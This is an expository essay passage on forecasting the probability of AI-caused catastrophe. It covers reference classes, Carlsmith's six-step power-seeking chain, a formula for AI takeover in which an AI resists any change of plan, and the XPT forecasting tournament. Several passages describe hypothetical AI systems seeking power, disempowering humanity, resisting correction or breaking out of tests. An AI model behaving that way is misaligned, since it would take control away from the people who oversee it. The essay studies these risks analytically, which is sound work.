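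Koçak and colleagues cite the collaboration as independent support for their finding that causes and forecasts matter more than values. The participants' main disagreements fit this finding, since they were about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. But the exercise was a weak test of whether values divide people, because participants were debating how likely extinction is, which does not directly depend on how bad it would be. Its medians also do not represent experts or superforecasters in general, because the institute picked people for their opposing views.

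The remaining explanation was a difference in worldview that went beyond AI. Worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger. Sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within a few decades look very unlikely. Worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

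## Putting a probability on an event that has never happened

The worried forecasters thought of extinct mammals, and the sceptics thought of how slowly the world usually changes. They were using different reference classes, meaning different sets of past cases from which to estimate how often such an event happens. A car insurer, for example, looks at past accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that choosing a different set of drivers might change the insurer's estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For superintelligence, the choice of reference class can change the estimate from almost zero to more than 50%.

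### Starting from past cases

People have introduced hundreds of major technologies, and none has wiped out humanity. Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like that into a probability. If something has failed to happen in n cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next case at:

1 / (n + 2)

If we count 100 past technologies, none of which caused human extinction, Laplace's rule of succession gives AI about a 1% chance of doing so. But most technologies, such as the railway, could never have killed everyone. Someone who counts only those that might have could include just two, nuclear weapons and engineered germs, and the rule then gives 25%. Nobody should believe either figure, because the difference between them comes entirely from which technologies someone counts.

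The record is also unavoidably incomplete, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the same problem in the safety case for a particle collider. Physicists had argued that the collider was safe because cosmic rays cause equally violent collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are.

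Using species that met a more capable one as the comparison gives a much higher starting estimate. Palaeontologists estimate that North America lost roughly seven in ten of its groups of large mammals around the time humans arrived, although a changing climate may also have contributed. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, lost perhaps one in five. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) calls this kind of comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. He thinks it matters more that people choose how to train AI and where to use it, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans.

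Failed prophecies suggest a starting probability near zero. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) goes back to 1014, when Vikings had driven out the English king and the Archbishop of York told his listeners that the world was "nearing the end". Predictions of total extinction are an odd reference class, though, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Failed predictions of smaller disasters are better evidence. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and nothing on that scale happened. Hopeful predictions have a poor record too. In 1954 the head of the American atomic energy agency looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter".

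Narayanan and Kapoor reject reference classes like these for AI because none of them shows whether anyone can build or control superintelligence. That is a good reason not to treat 1% or 70% as a finding, but a person's choice of class still shows what they have assumed. Starting from the record of technologies means treating superintelligence as a tool, while starting from the mammals means treating it as a rival. People can argue about which it would behave more like, and to some extent test it.

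### Extraordinary claims

Williams's more general reason for starting low is that crazy things rarely happen and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. If superintelligence arrived and remade the world within a few years, that would be the largest and fastest transformation in history.

Farming and industry are the usual examples of changes comparable in scale to superintelligence. Two such changes in about 10,000 years is two in about 1,000 decades, so a decade picked at random has about a 0.2% chance of starting another, or odds of 1 to 499.

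The 2020s differ from a randomly chosen decade, however. One reply in the discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade that already has surprising AI progress and a fair number of experts who take the possibility seriously. By Bayes' rule, if such signs are 50 times as likely in a decade that starts a transformation as in one that doesn't, odds of 1 to 499 rise to 50 to 499, or about 9%. If they are only five times as likely, the probability is about 1%.

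Expert excitement alone probably justifies only a small multiplier. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Results justify a larger multiplier, since no earlier decade had machines that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Williams is broadly sympathetic to scepticism, but he accepts that he knows of no conclusive argument for it, and he thinks sceptics must allow that the other side could be right.

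Starting with a low probability should also make people doubt promises that AI will end disease by 2035, because they require the same transformation. How dangerous superintelligence would be once it arrived is a separate question.

Some sceptics say that forecasts of superintelligence have no basis at all. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that nobody can say which operations a machine would have to carry out to build another machine smarter than people, so the claim that this will happen soon is pure speculation. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by this standard nobody could ever forecast an invention before making it. He quotes Nassim Taleb's remark that anyone able to predict the wheel in detail would already know how to build one. Häggström is right that a forecast can have a basis even if nobody yet knows how to build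 the invention. In 1895 an engineer could reasonably have expected aeroplanes from the progress of gliders and engines, but would have struggled to justify a date.

### Breaking the event into steps

A forecaster can ask what would have to happen before the event, instead of how often similar events have happened. Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened.

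| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
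| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Separating the first two steps avoids the mistake of forecasting what AI could do instead of what it will do. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a philosopher and one of the three who wrote about colliders, lists this among 14 errors people make when they predict the arrival of AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

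Small changes in the probability of each step produce large changes in the overall probability. Six steps at 80% each give 0.8⁶, or 26%, while six at 60% give 5%. Two people could agree that every step is more likely than not and still differ fivefold on the result. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his best guess moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". In May 2022, about a year after he released the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the steps, but raising the two 40% steps to 57% would have been enough to produce that increase.

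Critics say that multiplying probabilities over a long chain of steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call any step 98% likely, so every extra step lowers the total too much. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. In a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, most reassuring assumptions about AI have failed, and the next step should look more likely than it does today. Finally, disaster may be possible without every step. Carlsmith accepts this last point, calls his figure a lower bound for the kind of catastrophe he describes, and would add a percentage point or two to allow for it.

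*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* uses a more extreme chain, multiplying the probabilities of ten steps to get 0.4%. It gives a 40% probability to one step, that AI will learn faster than people do. A commenter questioned whether this step was necessary, since people learn most physical skills within ten years and the forecast allowed twenty. If the commenter is right, removing that step multiplies the final estimate by two and a half.

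Carlsmith tested for this bias by compressing the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as a list of ways things could go well. These tests are weak because he was used to thinking about the original six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also warns that people who name a single probability for the whole event may make the opposite mistake and forget how many separate things it requires.

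People can also inflate the total by counting only routes to disaster. In a comment on From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a reader admitted being generally reluctant to assign zero probability to any specific doom scenario. The reader added up the scenarios and still got a low total, but someone with a better imagination could list twenty, give each 1%, and reach nearly 20%. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a similar effect in 1994. When they asked students what share of deaths came from natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. Listing twenty ways AI could cure diseases would probably inflate hopes in the same way.

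One remedy is to describe the safe outcomes as well, so that everything has to add up to 100%. Growiec and Prettner do this with four probabilities, each conditional on the events before it:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within the chosen period.
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
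- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at first cannot correct them when circumstances change.

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The part before the plus sign covers an AI that has the wrong goals when it takes over, and the part after it covers one that starts well but goes wrong later, perhaps because it slowly damages the environment and resists any change of plan. The three remaining outcomes are safe: no transformative AI, transformative AI that leaves people in charge, and a takeover by an AI whose goals are good and stay good. Applying the formula to three of the paper's illustrations, listed under the paper's own names, shows how much a single p(doom) can leave out.

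| Illustration | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Doom | AI in charge, good outcome | People still in charge | No transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 19% | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5% | 70% | 0% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15% | 65% | 20% | 0% |

People who held these three views would give a similar p(doom) but expect very different things to happen this century. Growiec and Prettner invented the inputs to match well-known estimates, and they know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

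The formula makes disaster certain once an AI with the wrong goals takes over. It also makes disaster impossible while people stay in charge, because Growiec and Prettner left out accidents and deliberate misuse. Carlsmith's chain shows his estimate that, even after a trillion dollars of damage, people would have a 60% chance of stopping the problem before they lost power. The formula includes that chance in p₂, so readers can't see it separately.

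### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any probability that comes out of an argument holds only if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues include the possibility of error like this:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a careful argument puts the risk from superintelligence at 0.1%. There is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 10%:

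0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.095% + 0.5% = 0.595%, or about 0.6%

The answer is six times the original figure, and most of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if it is wrong, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. An error term that small makes almost no difference when the original estimate is already 10%.

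Serious mistakes are common even in well-understood sciences. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski describes how physicists at Los Alamos calculated before the first atomic test in 1945 that it would not set the atmosphere on fire. He thinks they could trust the answer because the laws involved were fairly well understood. Yet in 1954 designers at the same laboratory predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers had ignored a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

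The collider's safety case had a similar weakness. In a calculation with about thirty steps, physicists had estimated a chance of less than two in a billion per year that the machine would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that the calculation was wrong somewhere. The collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected the reasoning about cosmic rays. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to courts, where a judge who hears that a risk is tiny also needs to know how likely the assessment is to be flawed.

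Arguments about superintelligence have had far less testing than nuclear physics, so 5% is probably a modest allowance for error. LeCun's reported estimate is below 0.01%. If the risk would be 10% should his reasons turn out to be wrong, he needs to be more than 99.9% sure that they are right. Allowing for error also brings very high estimates down. Suppose an argument makes extinction 99% likely, there is a 20% chance that it is flawed, and the risk would then be 10%:

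0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10% = 81.2%

A second argument can reduce the chance of error if it is independent of the first. One safety study for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. It then argued that even if they didn't, we could already tell from ageing stars whether they were dangerous. Two arguments that both assume AI will remain a tool give much less protection against error, because both fail if that assumption is wrong.

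The formula still needs a figure for the risk if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate it. People have to estimate it from a reference class or another argument, so it is partly a guess.

Carlsmith has also suggested checking whether a very low estimate is consistent with how someone expects to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should think it less than 10% likely that they will ever put it at 10%. If they think that rise is 30% likely, their estimate today should already be at least 3%. Likewise, someone who is 99% sure of doom should think it less than 10% likely that their estimate will ever fall to 90%.

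### Ranges and combined estimates

A person who has made all these adjustments may still find 2% and 20% equally defensible. They can express this with imprecise probabilities, by holding a range that contains every probability they consider reasonable instead of a single credence.

Betting is one way to understand such a range. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an AI model copies itself to outside computers by 2030. Someone who puts the probability at exactly 20% will buy the ticket for anything under $20 and sell it for anything over. Someone whose range runs from 5% to 50% will buy below $5 and sell above $50, but is not obliged to do either at prices in between.

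Evidence shifts both ends of a probability range. If a test result is twice as likely in worlds where the event happens, Bayes' rule doubles the odds at each end, so a range of 5% to 50% becomes about 10% to 67%. But a range of 0 to 100% never moves, because doubling the odds leaves both 0% and 100% unchanged. Philosophers call this inertia. A person who really held that the probability could be anything would never learn from evidence.

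A range of probabilities also differs from a range of dates. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he is 80% sure it will come between about three and more than a hundred years from now. His probabilities are precise, even though the date is very uncertain. They would be imprecise if he could not decide whether the 80% should be 60% or 90%. He also lists quoting the middle of a forecast without its spread as an error.

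Forecasters can roughly judge how wide a range to give from how much estimates change from month to month. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Ord, reports that the average forecast on the website Metaculus for the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and had completely changed his mind two months later. Some of this movement is a proper response to new evidence, but people whose estimates had moved that far should not have given them to the nearest percentage point.

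Ord also warns against using the same words for different events, but a commenter on *Broad Timelines* found that the essay does this itself. It treats three events as a single milestone: AI that could overpower humanity, AI that makes half of all people unemployable, and AI that doubles the pace of technology. The commenter thinks these could arrive years apart and would forecast each one separately.

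Another way to deal with conflicting estimates is to combine them, but the result depends heavily on the method. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% and the median worried participant at 20%. The simple average is:

(0.12% + 20%) / 2 = 10.06%

The geometric mean of the odds, the method that Mara and Leo used to combine their views, gives a much lower figure. The odds are about 0.0012 and 0.25:

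√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%

The simple average suits someone who thinks that one group is right but cannot tell which. An even chance of a 20% risk or almost none gives that person a risk of about 10%. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks that each group has part of the evidence. With this method, if a new result doubles both groups' odds, the combined odds double too, so the groups can combine their views before or after the result and get the same answer.

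Each method can give one side too much influence. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the simple average would still have been about 10%, but the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.17%. A single answer of exactly zero would have made the geometric mean zero. Low estimates barely affect the simple average, and anyone who wants a high result can get one by giving a high number.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Bates, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates argues that averages mislead when estimates for the steps differ by factors of ten or a hundred, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. But a person who doesn't know which world they live in has to count the dangerous ones too. If the risk is 1% in nine worlds out of ten and 60% in the tenth, the overall risk is 6.9%. In the online discussion of the paper,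 someone who defended the geometric mean as the default for this problem accepted that there was also a reasonable case for simple averages.

### Whether to state a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these figures. They write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence. They find only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can point to similar past events, but AI extinction has no good reference class. A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the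 probability of extinction at 0.25% or less and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't show that a forecaster is right about something this rare.

They suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Carlsmith admits to a version of this selection effect, since most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. Selection can also lower estimates, as it may have among the industry researchers in Field's survey.

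Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and "the experts' median was 3%" is not a reason a sceptical citizen can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using such forecasts or to academics studying them.

Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Hickman notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a risk as "negligible". Such words are poor substitutes for numbers. When a CIA analyst asked 23 NATO officers to put percentages on phrases such as "probably" and "almost certainly", their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI would increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

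Declining to act is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it in the cold. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning, but managers still had to decide whether to launch or wait, with only rough expert judgement to go on.

A decision about a risk reveals less about the decision-maker's probability estimate than people sometimes claim. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion. A government that weighs average costs and benefits should adopt the rule if the chance of the loss is above 1% and reject it if the chance is below 1%. If it rejects the rule, we can infer that it puts the chance below 1%, but not whether its estimate is 0.9% or one in a million. A government might also reject the rule for a reason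 unrelated to probability, such as a right that the rule would violate.

Hickman's best example is the invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before it happened, while newspapers were contradicting one another. The example supports forecasting in geopolitics, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept, but it gives little support to forecasts of extinction, which can't be checked within weeks. Her argument is stronger when it concerns how an estimate would change. She imagines two people who put the probability of extinction at one in a million and 10%, and who then learn that AI has helped attackers shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person's estimate rises to one in a thousand, but the second's rises only to 10.2%, because the second person had expected something of the kind.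 Giving numbers makes it clear that they disagree about the next few years, which would have been hidden if they had said only "unlikely" and "quite possible".

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a p(doom) estimate alone should not settle a policy, though, as Hickman points out, omitting the estimate does not remove the judgement behind it. A minister would learn more from the steps in a table like Carlsmith's than from its final estimate of 5%, because each step is a claim the minister's advisers can dispute.

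An unreliable estimate also doesn't entitle anyone to assume the answer they prefer, which is another error on Ord's list. He imagines a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. A mayor who hears that the experts disagree might choose the later date because it is cheaper. Ord thinks the mayor should draw up an evacuation plan now and also start building lava barriers, which would take more than a year to finish.

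## Deciding whose forecasts to trust and how far to update

A mayor whose volcano experts disagree would want to know which of them had been right about earlier eruptions. Nobody has a record of forecasting superintelligence, so people deciding whom to trust have to look at forecasts of smaller and nearer events, then judge how well accuracy on those predicts accuracy on superintelligence.

### Scoring forecasts

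Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. She could achieve that by forecasting the long-run frequency of rain every day, so good calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards people for telling rainy days from dry ones. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

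Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Ana forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Bo says 80% on the three rainy days and 10% on the seven dry ones.

Ana: (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21

Bo: (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.019

Ana is perfectly calibrated. Bo is slightly off, because it rained on every day he gave an 80% chance of rain, but his forecasts are more useful for planning a picnic. The Brier score also encourages honesty, since a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance gets the best expected score by saying 30%.

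None of this works well for extinction by 2100. Most of today's forecasters will be dead before the question closes. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% about 0.00001, a difference far too small to show who was the better forecaster. A prize for accuracy can be paid only if humanity survives, so a forecaster who cares only about winning it should say 0%.

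### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a partial substitute in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two teams, and reward each person for predicting the other team's median answer. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. Forecasters also get their scores within days.

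To test reciprocal scoring, the researchers asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win $100 for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third had its winners drawn by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible, the group trying to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

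These questions closed within a month, and people could look up the current oil price, so predicting the truth was nearly the same task as predicting a superforecaster's answer. For extinction, the two tasks may be very different. An AI researcher who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other team to say 1% earns more by writing 1%.

The teams can also agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win only if they give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Nobody gains by giving a different answer from the others. The proposed remedy is to include people known to work hard, so that everyone else expects a careful answer. This helps prevent lazy answers, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the careful people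 share.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures a "silver standard" to use alongside the gold standard of real outcomes. They recommend asking forecasters for both their own estimates and their predictions of other people's estimates. A forecaster can then state an unusual view without pretending that others share it.

### The 2022 tournament

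The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered questions about the near and distant future, discussed their answers in teams and wrote down their reasons. They could also earn rewards for persuasive arguments and for correctly forecasting smaller events that could lead to a disaster, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

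| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was six times the superforecasters', but their estimate for the smaller catastrophe was only about twice as high. Many superforecasters evidently thought a terrible war or plague was possible but doubted that it would kill everyone.

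In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says researchers don't know how to get reliable answers about such small probabilities. For example, in a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median answer to one version of a question about extinction was 5%. The median was one in 15 million when people were given different examples and asked for odds instead of percentages.

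The experts weren't a neutral sample of their professions either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority. Some participants later complained about careless entries, including one that put the number of people yet to be born below 100.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, though they could still have been right about AI.

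Participants with the best reciprocal scores tended to give the lowest estimates of extinction from AI. This doesn't show that the best forecasters were the least worried. People often assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own view is close to the median has an advantage in guessing it.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

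Neither group's typical member beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the present trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend formula. Such formulas do well when most things change slowly and few unlikely events happen. They give no warning of an event that breaks the trend, so their success is little evidence about whether superintelligence would break it.

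The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their beliefs about any of the long-range risks. It had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but the most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently side with the worried or the sceptical.

### Updating on four surprises

Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The ratio is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

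| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Suppose someone in 2022 saw an even chance that the experts had the better picture of AI progress and an even chance that the superforecasters did. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn, if the results are independent:

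1 × 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65, or odds of 65 to 1, which is a credence of 98.5%

The four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this raised all the scores together. If the results are one surprise measured four times, a fair ratio is the geometric mean of their ratios, about 2.8, which gives a credence of 74%. If they amount to two separate surprises, the ratio is about 8 and the credence 89%. The olympiad was a somewhat different challenge from the three tests, so a ratio of 8 seems defensible, but not the 65 that comes from treating all four results as independent.

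Even the experts gave the olympiad result less than a 1 in 11 chance. Someone who had given it 50% in 2022 would now deserve more trust than either group.

These results don't justify trusting specialists in general. Climate experts also expected faster change in their own field than superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 for superforecasters and an actual price of $7.50. Experts on a technology may simply tend to expect it to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

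The update on catastrophe should be much smaller than the update on speed. Imagine a sceptic and a worried person who both began with a 25% credence in fast AI progress. The sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if progress is fast and 0.1% if it is slow. The worried person says 10% and 2%. A ratio of 8 raises their credence in fast progress from 25% to 73%:

Sceptic before: 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1% = 0.33%

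Sceptic after: 0.73 × 1% + 0.27 × 0.1% = 0.76%

Worried person before: 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

Worried person after: 0.73 × 10% + 0.27 × 2% = 7.8%

Both estimates roughly double, so the worried person's is still about ten times as high as the sceptic's. They learned something about how quickly AI improves, but nothing about whether people can control it.

The tournament's figures fit this pattern. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.2%, or about 1% if human-level or transformative AI arrived by 2070. So even if they had been certain that such AI would arrive by then, their estimate would have been well below the experts' 3%. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* adds that participants had agreed more about near-term AI than about its risks, so the early results tested the smaller part of their disagreement.

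A result is evidence that fast AI is dangerous only if it is more likely when fast AI leads to disaster than when equally fast AI goes well. An AI winning a mathematics medal is no more likely in the first case. Models breaking out of tests and attacking other companies' systems might be, though people also disagree about what that implies.

More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91). A forecaster who gives a low probability usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, so a long run of small successes can hide a bad forecast.

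### Later records

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most had some experience in the field, half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If people who worry about AI systematically exaggerate its progress, this group should have overestimated it.

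| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

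The forecasters were good at predicting machines' test scores but poor at predicting their effects on the world, overestimating some and underestimating others. People who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. One year's results could not show which group was right, because someone can expect high test scores and still doubt that they bring machines closer to replacing people.

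People worried about AI often cite Daniel Kokotajlo's record first. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. He correctly predicted a boom in chatbots, very large investments and models that handle pictures as well as text. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at an expert level in 2025, but Meta built a strong player in 2022. He also expected propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened in the way he described. He deserves credit for getting the general direction right, but he gave few probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the story. Readers also remember it partly because its predictions did well, and they have forgotten hundreds of other stories about the 2020s.

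Superforecasters have since come to expect at least some kinds of AI progress sooner. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the institute's short account of this in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It points out that many respondents who gave early dates also said the milestone would mean little. The human score dates from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, many of them about weather, sport or finance, where data is plentiful. The organisers also test many systems, so one might pass by luck. Good Judgment has a business reason to raise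 these objections, but they come from the full report and concern whether the test measures what people think it does.

Other tests show AI catching up quickly. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested leading language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to have better Brier scores than the human crowd but remained clearly behind a group of experts. A year later, an AI system came third in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, behind two people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Alexander, who writes the blog, judged the best people and the best systems too close to separate. Some founders told him of huge profits in prediction markets, but founders with large losses would have had less reason to mention them.

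Alexander also asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. His own movement has put much of its money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided that these systems were probably not good at this kind of question, then admitted that he had rejected their answers the first time they seriously conflicted with his views. His reason may be sound, since nobody has tested the systems on unprecedented treaties. But anyone who accepts it should be equally doubtful when an AI forecaster gives a welcome answer about superintelligence.

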